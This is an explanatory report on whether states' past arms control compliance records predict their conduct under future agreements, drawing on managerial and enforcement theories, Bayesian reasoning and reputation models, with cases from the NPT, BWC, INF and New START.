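# Does a state's past arms control compliance predict whether it will keep agreements on new technologies?

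## What a compliance record is and what it would mean for it to predict

Arms control is cooperation between states, usually rivals, to limit, ban or monitor weapons. The Congressional Research Service's treaty catalogue, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), defines it more broadly as any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. No world government enforces these agreements. Simmons's review article *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010) sets out the most common view among political scientists, that the agreements must therefore be "self-enforcing", meaning that each party complies for as long as it gains more from the agreement than from breaking it.

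A government considering a new agreement needs to forecast what the other side will do. The other side's record under earlier agreements is the obvious evidence, though it is harder to judge how much that record should change the forecast. *Arms Control, Compliance, and the Law*, a text from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, states that the degree of compliance to expect from a treaty under negotiation "must be inferred from the record of the past", along with signs such as a willingness to accept more intrusive inspections.

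Diplomats and legislators often cite compliance records in their arguments. When the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed document, the US representative blamed Iran, "a prolific Treaty violator", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Iran's representative replied that the United States, Britain and France were themselves in manifest violation because they refused to give up their arsenals. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) recounts that some members of Congress cite Russia's noncompliance when discussing a new nuclear treaty, while others, looking at the same record, urge negotiations.

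### The agreements

Six agreements come up repeatedly in these arguments.

| Agreement | Year | What it bans or limits | Means of verification | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968, in force 1970 | States without nuclear weapons may not acquire them; the five recognised nuclear powers may not pass them on | Declarations and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | In force, 191 parties |
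| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1972, in force 1975 | Developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons | None; no inspection body | In force, 189 parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | 1993, in force 1997 | Developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons; parties must destroy their stocks | Declarations and inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | In force |
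| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles | Each side's own satellites and other sensors | Ended; US withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987, in force 1988 | All US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchanges, satellites and, until 2001, on-site inspections | Ended; US withdrew in 2019 |
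| New START | 2010, in force 2011 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each for the US and Russia | Data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections, until Russia suspended its part in 2023 | Expired 5 February 2026; no successor |

The surviving treaties are under some strain. An Iranian legislator said in November 2026 that parliament had drafted several bills for leaving the NPT and was waiting for the leadership to decide (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026). In December the UN Secretary-General told a working group on the BWC that the convention has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). In September the Kremlin complained that talks on replacing New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia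 Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The American, Chinese and Russian leaders did agree in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026), but that is a non-binding statement of purpose.

### Compliance, adherence, violation, withdrawal, verification

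Compliance is conduct that matches what a binding agreement requires. For example, the United States complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention's disarmament requirement when it destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023, and the OPCW verified the destruction.

Adherence means keeping to a commitment, including a political one with no legal force. The U.S. State Department's yearly report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), uses "compliance" for binding agreements and "adherence" for the rest. Until New START expired in February 2026, staying within its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads was a matter of compliance for Russia. Six days after the treaty expired, Russian officials said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. If Russia keeps that promise, it will be adhering to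 a political commitment, even though the warhead limit is the same.

A violation is conduct that breaks an obligation while the obligation still binds the state. For instance, the State Department finds that North Korea was violating both the NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons and its safeguards article when it announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. Withdrawal means leaving an agreement under its own exit terms, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty, which ends the obligation without breaking it.

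Verification means gathering evidence on compliance and judging from it whether a party is keeping the agreement. In September 2026, IAEA inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant. But Iran has not let them into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and the agency cannot establish what has happened to the country's near-weapons-grade uranium, as Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Iran says it will fully resume its safeguards obligations when conditions permit.

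Some conduct is hard to classify under these terms. In 2023 Russia "suspended" its participation in New START, ending inspections and data exchanges while promising to respect the limits on weapons. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid because the treaty has no clause for it, and treated it as a violation. The United States then withheld its own data and stopped facilitating Russian inspections, which it classed as a lawful countermeasure. The two states did much the same thing, but on the American reading only Russia has a violation on its record.

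### The record is not the conduct

A compliance record is what is known about how a state kept its agreements, which may differ from how it actually kept them. Before 1991, Iraq had a good record despite its extensive covert nuclear weapons programme, because the IAEA's yearly inspections of declared sites had missed nearly all of it.

How strongly a clean record indicates compliance depends on the detection probability, the chance that a violation would be discovered. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is cheating. If inspectors who would catch nine cheats in ten find nothing, the analyst should lower that estimate to about 2%. If the inspectors would catch only one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. A clean record under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is closer to the second case.

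Bad marks also need careful reading, because the State Department distinguishes a finding of violation from a "compliance concern", where it has reason for suspicion but legal or factual doubt remains. Critics doubt even some of the firmer findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* faulted an earlier edition of the department's compliance report for offering little evidence. The report also contains no findings that relate solely to potential future compliance, so anyone who uses it to forecast is adding their own inference.

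The compliance record is also incomplete because states choose which agreements to make and join. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but never signed the NPT, so they have no record of violating it. Because of this selection effect, the observed record is not a random sample of how states would behave under all possible agreements. Simmons warns that almost all studies of how treaties influence states face this problem, and that the statistical remedies are "highly imperfect". Many of the agreements that states did join also required little of them. The Congressional Research Service observes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either superpower to change its planned nuclear forces significantly. Such agreements have little depth, meaning that they require little departure from what a state would have done anyway, so keeping one is weak evidence that a state would keep a demanding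 one.

### Why an open exit and a secret breach are different evidence

Withdrawal and violation support different forecasts, although both can end with a state doing what the treaty forbade and people often count both as unreliability. On one account that Simmons describes, a government that breaks a legal agreement reveals to other states both its attitude to that particular rule and its respect for law itself. A government that gives notice and leaves reveals only its attitude to the rule. Its partners are also warned and can respond, whereas a secret violator keeps benefiting from their restraint while it builds the forbidden weapon.

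The American withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties are a reason to doubt that Washington will stay in an agreement it comes to dislike, but they are much weaker evidence that it would cheat while still a member. A hidden weapons programme is a reason to distrust a state's declarations and insist on inspections, even if the state has never withdrawn from an agreement. A partner worried about exit would want long notice periods and a plan for what to do after a withdrawal, while one worried about cheating would concentrate on negotiating access for inspectors.

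Every withdrawal from a treaty is public, but a breach enters the record only if someone detects it. A state that cheats can therefore have a better record for years than one that withdraws. Withdrawing also does not erase a state's earlier conduct from the record, as North Korea's case shows.

### What "predict" means here

States that broke one agreement may well break the next one more often than other states do, but that alone would not show that the record is useful. A state that fears its neighbour's army might cheat on one treaty and, twenty years later, on another for the same reason. An analyst who already knew about the fear would have expected both breaches, and would have learned nothing from the first that helped predict the second.

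Suppose a forecast of whether a state will keep a new agreement already accounts for the state's interests, the agreement's terms, and the chance that a violation would be detected. In this report, the state's compliance record counts as predictive if adding it changes the forecast probability and makes such forecasts more accurate.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds that the state will keep the agreement, after the analyst has looked at the record, equal

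[P(K | B) / P(not K | B)] × [P(R | K, B) / P(R | not K, B)].

Say the baseline gives a 70% chance that a state will keep the agreement, and that the record contains one past breach. Suppose that among states in the same position, 20% of those that go on to keep such an agreement have a breach behind them, against 40% of those that go on to break it. The second bracket is then one half, and the forecast falls from 70% to about 54%. If the two shares were both 40%, the forecast would stay at 70%, however shocking the old breach was. (The figures are invented. Whether real ones exist is a matter for the statistical studies.)

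Holding the terms fixed also matters because negotiators react to records. The discovery of Iraq's programme led the IAEA to adopt an Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. If states with bad records face stricter inspection and behave well because of it, a comparison that ignores the terms will make the record look useless as a predictor when it is not.

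A forecaster must also specify which outcome they are predicting. The American report covers both Kyrgyzstan's conduct under a set of European confidence-building measures and North Korea's nuclear weapons, and a state's habit of filing paperwork late may not help predict whether it will run a secret weapons programme.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that a state's record predicts its conduct may mean any of three things.

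The same-treaty claim is that a state will keep behaving as it has under an agreement already in force. Britain's representative relied on it at the NPT conference, saying that Iran had failed to cooperate fully with the IAEA for more than two decades. This version is the easiest to believe, but the record itself may explain little of the continuity, since the state's interests, the treaty's terms and the inspectors have often stayed roughly the same too.

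The same-kind claim is that a state's compliance with one treaty predicts its compliance with another on similar weapons. For instance, its record under the INF Treaty or New START would predict its compliance with whatever might replace New START. The terms are different and the state's interests may have changed, but its motives and the ministries involved are still likely to be similar.

The new-technology claim uses a state's past record to predict its conduct in a field where it has no record. Someone who cites Russian missile violations as a reason against an agreement on artificial intelligence is making this claim. Simmons reports doubts in the research about whether reputation can sustain agreements across unrelated issues or where conduct is hard to observe, and a new technology may well present both difficulties. The baseline is also poor, because nobody yet knows the terms or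 how well inspectors could check them. People turn to the old record because of this uncertainty, but the uncertainty does not make the record more informative. Evidence for the same-treaty claim does not by itself support the new-technology claim.

### Two reasons a record might predict

One reason a compliance record might predict later behavior is that states differ in lasting ways. Some governments may have a stronger attachment to law, domestic critics who punish cheating, or an unaccountable military. In the literature that Simmons reviews, "committed types" are states that will accept serious political harm to ratify a treaty because they intend to keep it. Simmons adds that these models predict compliance but do not explain why some states are more committed. On this account, a breach helps outsiders see which type of state they are dealing with but does not change the state itself.

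The other possibility is that a first breach makes the next one easier. A secret programme leaves behind laboratories, trained people and practice at deceiving inspectors, and a government already known for cheating has less reputation to lose. If two states start out alike and one cheats, the breach itself can make that state more likely than the other to cheat later.

The two processes can produce identical figures. Suppose half of all states break any given agreement with a probability of 10% and the other half with a probability of 50%, and nobody can tell which states are which. The average probability is 30%, but 43% of the states that break their first agreement will break the second, compared with 24% of those that keep the first. Now suppose all states start at 30%, and breaking the first agreement raises a state's probability of breaking the second to 43%, while keeping it lowers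 that probability to 24%. A table of first and second agreements would look the same in both cases. Statisticians call the first case heterogeneity and the second state dependence, and telling them apart requires longer histories or an outside event, such as a change of regime.

These explanations call for different measures from a negotiator. If lasting traits lead a state to break agreements, it makes sense to ask at the start for demanding commitments that an insincere partner would refuse, and to revisit the forecast when the trait changes, perhaps with a new government. If one breach makes the next more likely, preventing the first matters a great deal, and after a breach the negotiator needs to check that the state has really dismantled the programme, whoever now governs. The explanations also differ in how well they carry over to new technologies. Laboratories and staff left over from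 a germ weapons programme would help a state break the BWC again but would be of little use for hiding a data centre. A general disregard for treaties, or a reputation already lost, could affect compliance with both kinds of agreement.

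## Theory: why states keep or break agreements

Whether a past breach predicts another depends on what caused it. A state that missed a deadline because it could not afford to dismantle its missiles may well keep the next agreement if someone else pays, but a state that hid missiles because it expected to gain from them will probably do so again if it expects a similar gain. Since the 1990s scholars have argued over which case is typical. The managerial school holds that most noncompliance comes from unclear rules, weak capacity and changed circumstances, and that consultation and help are the best response. The enforcement school holds that agreements that demand a lot of states last only if a state would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

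### The managerial school

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers with long government experience, gave the managerial view its best-known statement in *On Compliance* (1993). They start from the explicit assumption that states generally comply with their treaties. The legal scholar Louis Henkin had written that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Others often repeat this line, but Chayes and Chayes knew of nobody who had supplied evidence for it and doubted that anyone could. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no obvious way to weigh the invasions that happened against those that did not. Chayes and Chayes consider the opposite view, that states break their word whenever it suits them, just as untestable.

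Their reasons for presuming compliance are mostly about how governments work. Officials have little time, so once a treaty is in force they follow it by routine instead of repeatedly reconsidering whether it is worthwhile. Anyone in a ministry who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. States also choose which treaties to join, usually after long bargaining with other states and among their own agencies, so the text tends to fit their interests reasonably well. And officials generally accept that treaties are binding. A Soviet missile defence system would have prompted some American countermove even without the ABM Treaty, but building it in breach of the treaty would have provoked hostility across the board and endangered cooperation for a long time.

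If states mostly intend to comply, apparent violations need another explanation, and the first that Chayes and Chayes consider is ambiguous language. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 km from its border, and whether they met the requirement was debatable. The United States also tested the limits. In the 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), it promised not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification, yet it put opaque shelters over its missile silos during construction work. More detailed rules do not remove the problem, because they create their own loopholes.

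Chayes and Chayes judged that nearly all the arms control violations the United States alleged against the Soviet Union each year were debatable. The exception was a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 km from the nearest border. Their judgement was too generous, because the allegations included a secret biological weapons programme that turned out to be real.

Other breaches come from limited capacity. Even a poor state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but destroying weapons takes money and expertise. After the Soviet Union broke up, it was unclear whether its successor states had the money and expertise to carry out START, the treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons. Governments also struggle to control private firms. Suppliers in the United States and West Germany sold to Iraq's nuclear programme, although both governments presumably had the will and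 the means to stop such exports. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of them. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

Whether a state is complying also depends on the treaty's deadlines. START allowed seven years for its reductions, so a party could be far above the final limits in the third year and still be on schedule.

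Chayes and Chayes think a treaty can work without perfect compliance. They compare treaties to highway speed limits, which American drivers exceed by perhaps ten miles an hour without much objection from the police. How much deviation other parties will accept depends on what it threatens. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon plants that could have extracted plutonium for bombs. But the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, because one misplaced radar did not undo the basic bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences.

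The managerial remedies match these causes. Better procedures for settling disputes reduce ambiguity, and technical and financial assistance makes up for weak capacity. Transparency helps other parties see what a state is doing and question it. Chayes and Chayes call the resulting process "jawboning", in which the other parties ask a suspected violator for an explanation, examine that explanation in public and in private, and address each obstacle the state cites. A state with an honest difficulty gets help, while one that is cheating gradually runs out of excuses and must either comply or openly defy the treaty. The Soviet Union maintained for years that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, but it eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

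### Easy music

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. To explain why, they imagine a school board member who has supported cuts to music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that kept its funding. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals waste money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn where they once played Mahler. She can learn little from counting mistakes unless she knows how hard the music was.

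States rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to break, so the treaties that exist are disproportionately the ones that states found easy to keep. Because of this selection effect, a high rate of compliance might mean that states are willing to keep any agreement, or only that they avoid agreements that would need policing. Governments that doubt others will comply may refuse strict rules and settle for a looser agreement, according to Chayes and Chayes themselves, who nonetheless regard the looser agreement as a possible first step towards something more serious.

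In this comparison, the difficulty of the music corresponds to a treaty's depth, or how much it changes what states do. Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the treaty's limits with the situation when states signed it, or with a projection of the earlier trend, and they admit that both estimates are crude. The two estimates can also differ. If a state has 1,000 missiles and is adding 100 a year, a five-year freeze at 1,000 requires no change by the first measure but prevents 500 missiles by the second. If the state was about to stop building anyway, the second estimate is too high.

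### Why deeper treaties need stronger punishment

Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading states to show how depth and enforcement are connected. Each state does best if it taxes imports heavily while the other does not, but both do worse when both have high tariffs than when both have low ones (a prisoner's dilemma). Without a treaty, each state's tariff is 100%, and a treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage. If one state cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods, and both return to high tariffs.

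A state will comply if it would gain no more by cheating than it would lose through the punishment. Let T be the extra amount it gains in the period when it cheats, and G the benefit per period of having the treaty rather than not having it. The discount factor, δ, is the weight that the state gives to a benefit in the next period compared with the same benefit now. If the punishment lasts n periods and returns both states to where they would be without a treaty, compliance pays when

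T ≤ G × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

In the model, the discount factor δ is 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5%. A state that cheats therefore loses 0.95 times G if it is punished for one period, and 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 1.85, times G if it is punished for two. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment.

Deeper cuts increase the benefits of the treaty, but the temptation to cheat grows faster, so the punishment has to last longer. Longer punishment deters cheating only up to a limit, because losses in the distant future count for very little today. Even if the other state never returns to the treaty, the cheating state loses only 19 times G (0.95 / (1 − 0.95) × G). The temptation reaches that level when the treaty cuts tariffs by 37.19%, so even a threat to abandon the treaty permanently cannot sustain a deeper cut.

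The exact percentages depend on the example's payoffs, so they are not estimates of how far real states could cut tariffs, let alone arsenals. The relationship between an agreement's depth and the punishment needed to enforce it does carry over. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the violation, even if that loss is out of proportion to the harm done to the other side.

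This simple version leaves out how hard violations are to detect. If inspectors would catch a cheat only half the time, the expected loss from endless punishment falls from 19 to 9.5 times G, and the threat of punishment can no longer support as deep a treaty. Inspectors can also raise false alarms. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, warns that in arms control a state might retaliate against a violation that never happened and start a spiral of retaliation. He argues that it is better to demand stronger evidence before acting and then punish more severely, although politicians who wait for the evidence risk being accused of ignoring violations.

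### Shallow and deep arms control

Downs and colleagues cite several nuclear arms control agreements that were easy to keep. SALT I froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States was building none at the time, and the agreement let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. It also allowed both sides more submarine-launched missiles and did little to stop them from improving their weapons. SALT II, signed in 1979, required significant cuts in launchers and bombers, but it let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40% by 1985. The total number of nuclear weapons, including cruise missiles, could grow by 50–70%. Staying within such limits showed little beyond the superpowers' ability to carry out their own plans.

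Three later agreements are harder to reconcile with the theory. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) sharply reduced non-nuclear forces, and START cut delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by 40%. None of these treaties had provisions for punishing violators. Downs and colleagues are inclined to accept them as deep agreements that needed little enforcement. But they question how deep the agreements were, because that depth is usually measured against the arms production of a Soviet system that was coming to an end. They write that nobody would measure the depth of cooperation in NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour after the Second World War with its behaviour during it.

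This argument is more convincing for CFE and START, from 1990 and 1991, than for the INF Treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. But Mikhail Gorbachev was already changing Soviet policy in 1987. A bigger problem is that the argument could make the theory impossible to refute. If a state keeps a demanding treaty without any threat of punishment, a defender of the theory can always say that the state's interests must have changed and that the treaty was shallow after all. To avoid this, an analyst would have to estimate a treaty's depth before knowing whether the parties kept it.

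Downs and colleagues also consider a reply that managerialists might make, which is that depth and enforcement may be linked only in security, where the actors are different and rivalry has long dominated, and not in trade or the environment. They have some sympathy with this, but they point out that enforcement grew along with depth in trade too. When governments agreed to remove more trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a state that lost a dispute to block retaliation. A managerialist who made this reply would also be conceding a great deal about arms control. If security is the field in which states most need the threat of punishment, good compliance with ozone or labour treaties is a poor guide to how they will treat limits on weapons.

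### Cases that both schools claim

Some of the evidence fits either theory. From 1954 governments tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, with little success, because nobody could easily monitor a captain in mid-ocean. In 1978 they changed the rule to require separate ballast water tanks on new tankers, and compliance was close to 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port authorities could easily check the equipment and that the major oil companies had come to support stricter rules. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule made violations easier to detect and more expensive, so its success cannot show which change mattered more.

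Managerialists also point out that states rarely punish each other for breaking treaties. Downs replied in a 1998 article that punishment would be rare both if the threat of it worked and if it were irrelevant. For a better test, he and two colleagues examined 50 environmental agreements. Of these, 35 had no enforcement provisions beyond non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified a sanction or some other means of enforcement. The strength of enforcement correlated with depth at 0.74, but in this study they measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since states signed the agreement. The correlation could therefore mean that states attach enforcement to ambitious treaties, as Downs believes, or that enforcement made some treaties achieve more than others. Either explanation would count against the view that enforcement doesn't matter.

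Some broader evidence points in the same direction. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a health policy commentary, summarises research by Hoffman and colleagues. They found that treaties outside trade and finance had often failed to achieve their aims, and that enforcement mechanisms were the main feature negotiators could change to make treaties more effective.

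Downs also doubts that ambiguity and incapacity are always innocent explanations for noncompliance. A government may claim that a rule is unclear as cover for breaking it, and negotiators sometimes leave a text vague because they could not agree. Capacity is also partly a choice, since governments decide how much staff and money to devote to a treaty. Aid can even encourage noncompliance if other states learn that breaking the rules attracts funding. One way to tell the explanations apart is to watch how a state responds when its noncompliance is discovered. A state that was really confused by a rule should be eager to clarify it and able to settle the matter fairly easily.

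### After detection

Three decades before this debate, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. The following year he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* titled "After Detection—What?". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that a state will cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

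Iklé distinguished military responses that restore the balance from responses that punish. Suppose a state breaks a ban on nuclear tests, and its rival responds only by resuming its own tests. Iklé summed up the violator's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it comes out ahead if nobody catches it and is no worse off than if the treaty had never existed if somebody does.

This is compatible with the tariff model, in which the prospect of losing the treaty is enough to protect a modest agreement, because the two cases involve violators who value the treaty differently. A state that benefits from mutual restraint loses that benefit when the treaty ends, but a state that joined only to gain an advantage over a trusting rival loses almost nothing. For the second state, G is close to zero, so the threat to leave does not deter it. Deterring it requires a response that leaves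 it worse off than it would have been without any agreement.

Iklé wrote that such a response requires a "double sacrifice" from the country that makes it, by which he meant higher defence spending and a greater risk of an arms race. He expected governments to avoid responding, partly because other policies might seem more important than countering a violation that had already happened. He put little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, similarly argues that American governments today are reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the arms control process, and so keep observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped.

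Roberts writes that by 2001 many treaties had acquired their own bodies for handling compliance disputes, and the UN Security Council had taken on a role that Iklé hardly foresaw. But the spread of treaties with many members had created a new difficulty, because a violation may threaten only a few of those members. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed only limited political interest in North Korea's violations, and that East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

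### Combining help and sanctions

A government can offer help first and threaten penalties later, although both schools present these remedies as alternatives. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) found that the European Union does this, and that the combination works better than either alone. The European Commission gives member states money and guidance, and talks informally with a government that it suspects of breaking EU law. If that fails, it sends a formal notice, then a legal opinion, and finally takes the case to the European Court of Justice. Between 1978 and 2000 it opened 15,577 formal cases against twelve member states. Only 38% reached a legal opinion, and 11% went to the court.

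These figures alone do not show whether governments complied because the Commission had cleared up a misunderstanding or because they feared the next step. A 1993 rule change is more informative. Until then, a government that ignored a judgment faced only another lawsuit, and the number of ignored judgments kept growing. France left one unimplemented for eleven years. The 1993 change allowed the court to impose fines. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed daily penalties in 21 cases. The threat was usually enough to bring compliance, and the court imposed a penalty only once, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete.

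Tallberg also found that both schools were partly right about why states break EU rules. Spain refused to implement some directives because they conflicted with its existing regulations and would have been expensive. Finland's violations were procedural, because the semi-autonomous Åland Islands had their own legislative powers and were slow to adopt EU rules. Once Finland found a way to deal with this, the cases against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999.

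Arms control lacks much of what makes the European system effective. The EU has an independent prosecutor and a court whose rulings bind its members, and its citizens can sue their own governments in national courts. But Tallberg finds the same pattern in agreements with weaker institutions. Under the ozone treaties, consultation and aid resolved most problems, but Russia persistently failed to comply until other institutions threatened penalties. An arms control agreement could similarly start with clarification and help, then move to sanctions, though the parties would have to impose the sanctions themselves.

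### What the theories imply for forecasts

A managerialist treats a past breach as a reason to find out what went wrong. Using Finland's 290 cases in 1996 to predict its conduct in 1999 would have been a bad mistake, because the cause had gone. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the new agreement has clearer rules, enough funding and a realistic timetable. If nobody has fixed the problem, the old breach still predicts a new one, even if the government intends to comply. If a state kept breaking a rule after others had clarified it and offered help, even Chayes and Chayes would treat the breach as deliberate.

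The enforcement school is more sceptical about good records. Suppose a trustworthy government has a 98% chance of keeping a shallow treaty and an untrustworthy one has a 95% chance, since neither has much to gain by cheating. If an analyst starts out thinking the two types equally likely and sees a government keep ten such treaties, the probability that it is trustworthy should rise only to about 58%. If the chances for a deep treaty are 80% and 40%, keeping just one should raise the probability from 50% to 67%. (These figures are also invented, and they assume that each treaty is a separate test.) Counting the treaties a state has kept, without asking what each required, can be very misleading.

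On this view too, a breach may show only that the state expected at the time to gain more by cheating than it would lose, counting any damage to its reputation, and not that it has a lasting tendency to cheat. The same government could keep a shallow treaty and break a deep one without having changed. To forecast whether it will keep a new agreement, an analyst would need to make new estimates of the temptation to cheat, the chance of detection and the likely punishment.

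That last estimate also depends on other states' records. If the countries that would have to punish a violation have usually ignored violations, a potential violator has less to fear, whatever the treaty's terms. Chayes and Chayes mention speculation that American silence about the earlier Soviet radars contributed to the decision to build the one at Krasnoyarsk even farther from the border.

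## Theory: whether breaking one treaty says anything about another

Breaking a treaty may also make other governments less willing to enter other agreements with the state that broke it. Many scholars treat this loss of reputation as a main reason why states comply. Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that self-interested governments follow inconvenient rules partly to protect their reputations. Chayes and Chayes wrote that a state that goes back on a commitment damages its standing as a reliable partner. The law professor Andrew Guzman built a theory of international law on this idea. As Blandford (2011) summarises it in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a state that signs a treaty pledges its reputation as a kind of collateral, and a state with a bad reputation gets worse terms or no treaty at all.

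These arguments often assume that each state has a single reputation, so that breaking one treaty lowers trust that it will keep any other. If that were right, a forecaster could use a state's record under a fishing treaty to predict its behavior under a missile treaty.

### One reputation or many

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, could find no detailed justification for assuming that a state has a single reputation across all its agreements, so they considered two that supporters might give. The first is that a state has a lasting character, honest or dishonest. But we expect an honest person to be honest in most dealings, whereas states keep some agreements much better than others. When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States was paying its NATO bills but was behind on its UN dues. The second is that a state deliberately cultivates a good reputation.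 But it might decide that reliability matters more in trade than in environmental policy, and its partners would notice and judge it separately in each field.

They compare the problem to hiring a teenager. A family pays him to build a website because he claims to be an expert programmer, but he gets stuck on elementary problems. The family had also planned to pay him to look after their house, car and pets while they were away for two months. If he has only just moved into the neighbourhood, they may well decide that he is untrustworthy and drop that plan. If they have known him since he was a child, and he has always done his paid work faithfully, they will probably conclude only that he knows less about programming than he thinks. They will still let him look after the house, but they won't let him tutor their daughter in programming.

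Governments that have dealt with each other for decades have enough history to work out why one of them broke a particular agreement. A newly independent state, or one that has just changed its form of government, lacks that history, so a single breach can damage its reputation for keeping agreements of any kind.

### Costs that rise and fall

Downs and Jones trace most breaches to changes in the cost of compliance. A treaty brings a state some benefit, while the cost of keeping it moves up and down with the economy, domestic politics and other circumstances. The state breaks the treaty when the cost exceeds the benefit. A small rise in costs is enough to end compliance with a treaty that the state barely values, but it will keep a treaty it values highly through all but the largest rises. Downs and Jones conclude that a breach should lower expectations only for agreements that meet two conditions:

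1. the same or similar sources of changing costs affect them, and
2. the violator values them the same or less.

In an invented example, an artillery treaty is worth 10 units a year to a state, counting any penalty it would face for a breach, and a missile treaty is worth 30. Keeping either one normally costs 5. Then a recession begins, and it may become harder to pay for dismantling weapons and hosting inspectors. Any increase in cost is the same for both treaties. The state knows the new cost, but its neighbours think there is a 70% chance that it is still 5, a 20% chance that it is 20 and a 10% chance that it is 40.

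| What the state does | What the cost must be | What to expect of another treaty with the same costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both treaties | 5 | Compliance if the treaty is worth more than 5 |
| Breaks only the artillery treaty | 20 | Compliance if it is worth more than 20 |
| Breaks both | 40 | Compliance only if it is worth more than 40 |
| Breaks only the missile treaty | No single cost fits | The neighbours have misjudged what the treaties are worth, or the costs have different sources |

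Suppose the neighbours discover one breach before they know anything about the other treaty. If the state has broken the missile treaty, they can be sure that it has also broken the artillery treaty. If it has broken the artillery treaty, the chance that it has also broken the missile treaty rises from 10% to 33%. Downs and Jones's second condition is too strict, because it would leave that chance at 10%. Unless observers already know how far the burden of compliance has risen, a breach of a minor treaty should change their forecast for a major one. The first condition holds up better. If the state also has a treaty that becomes burdensome only when there is a rebellion near its border, none of these patterns should change the forecast for that treaty.

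Downs and Jones also argue that treaties rarely threaten violators with severe punishment, such as abandoning the treaty forever, because the burden of complying changes and governments know they will have bad years themselves. Many members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), for example, did not want aggressive enforcement, because high unemployment would at times push them to protect their own industries. Members of such a treaty expect occasional breaches when they join, so an occasional breach is poor evidence of bad faith.

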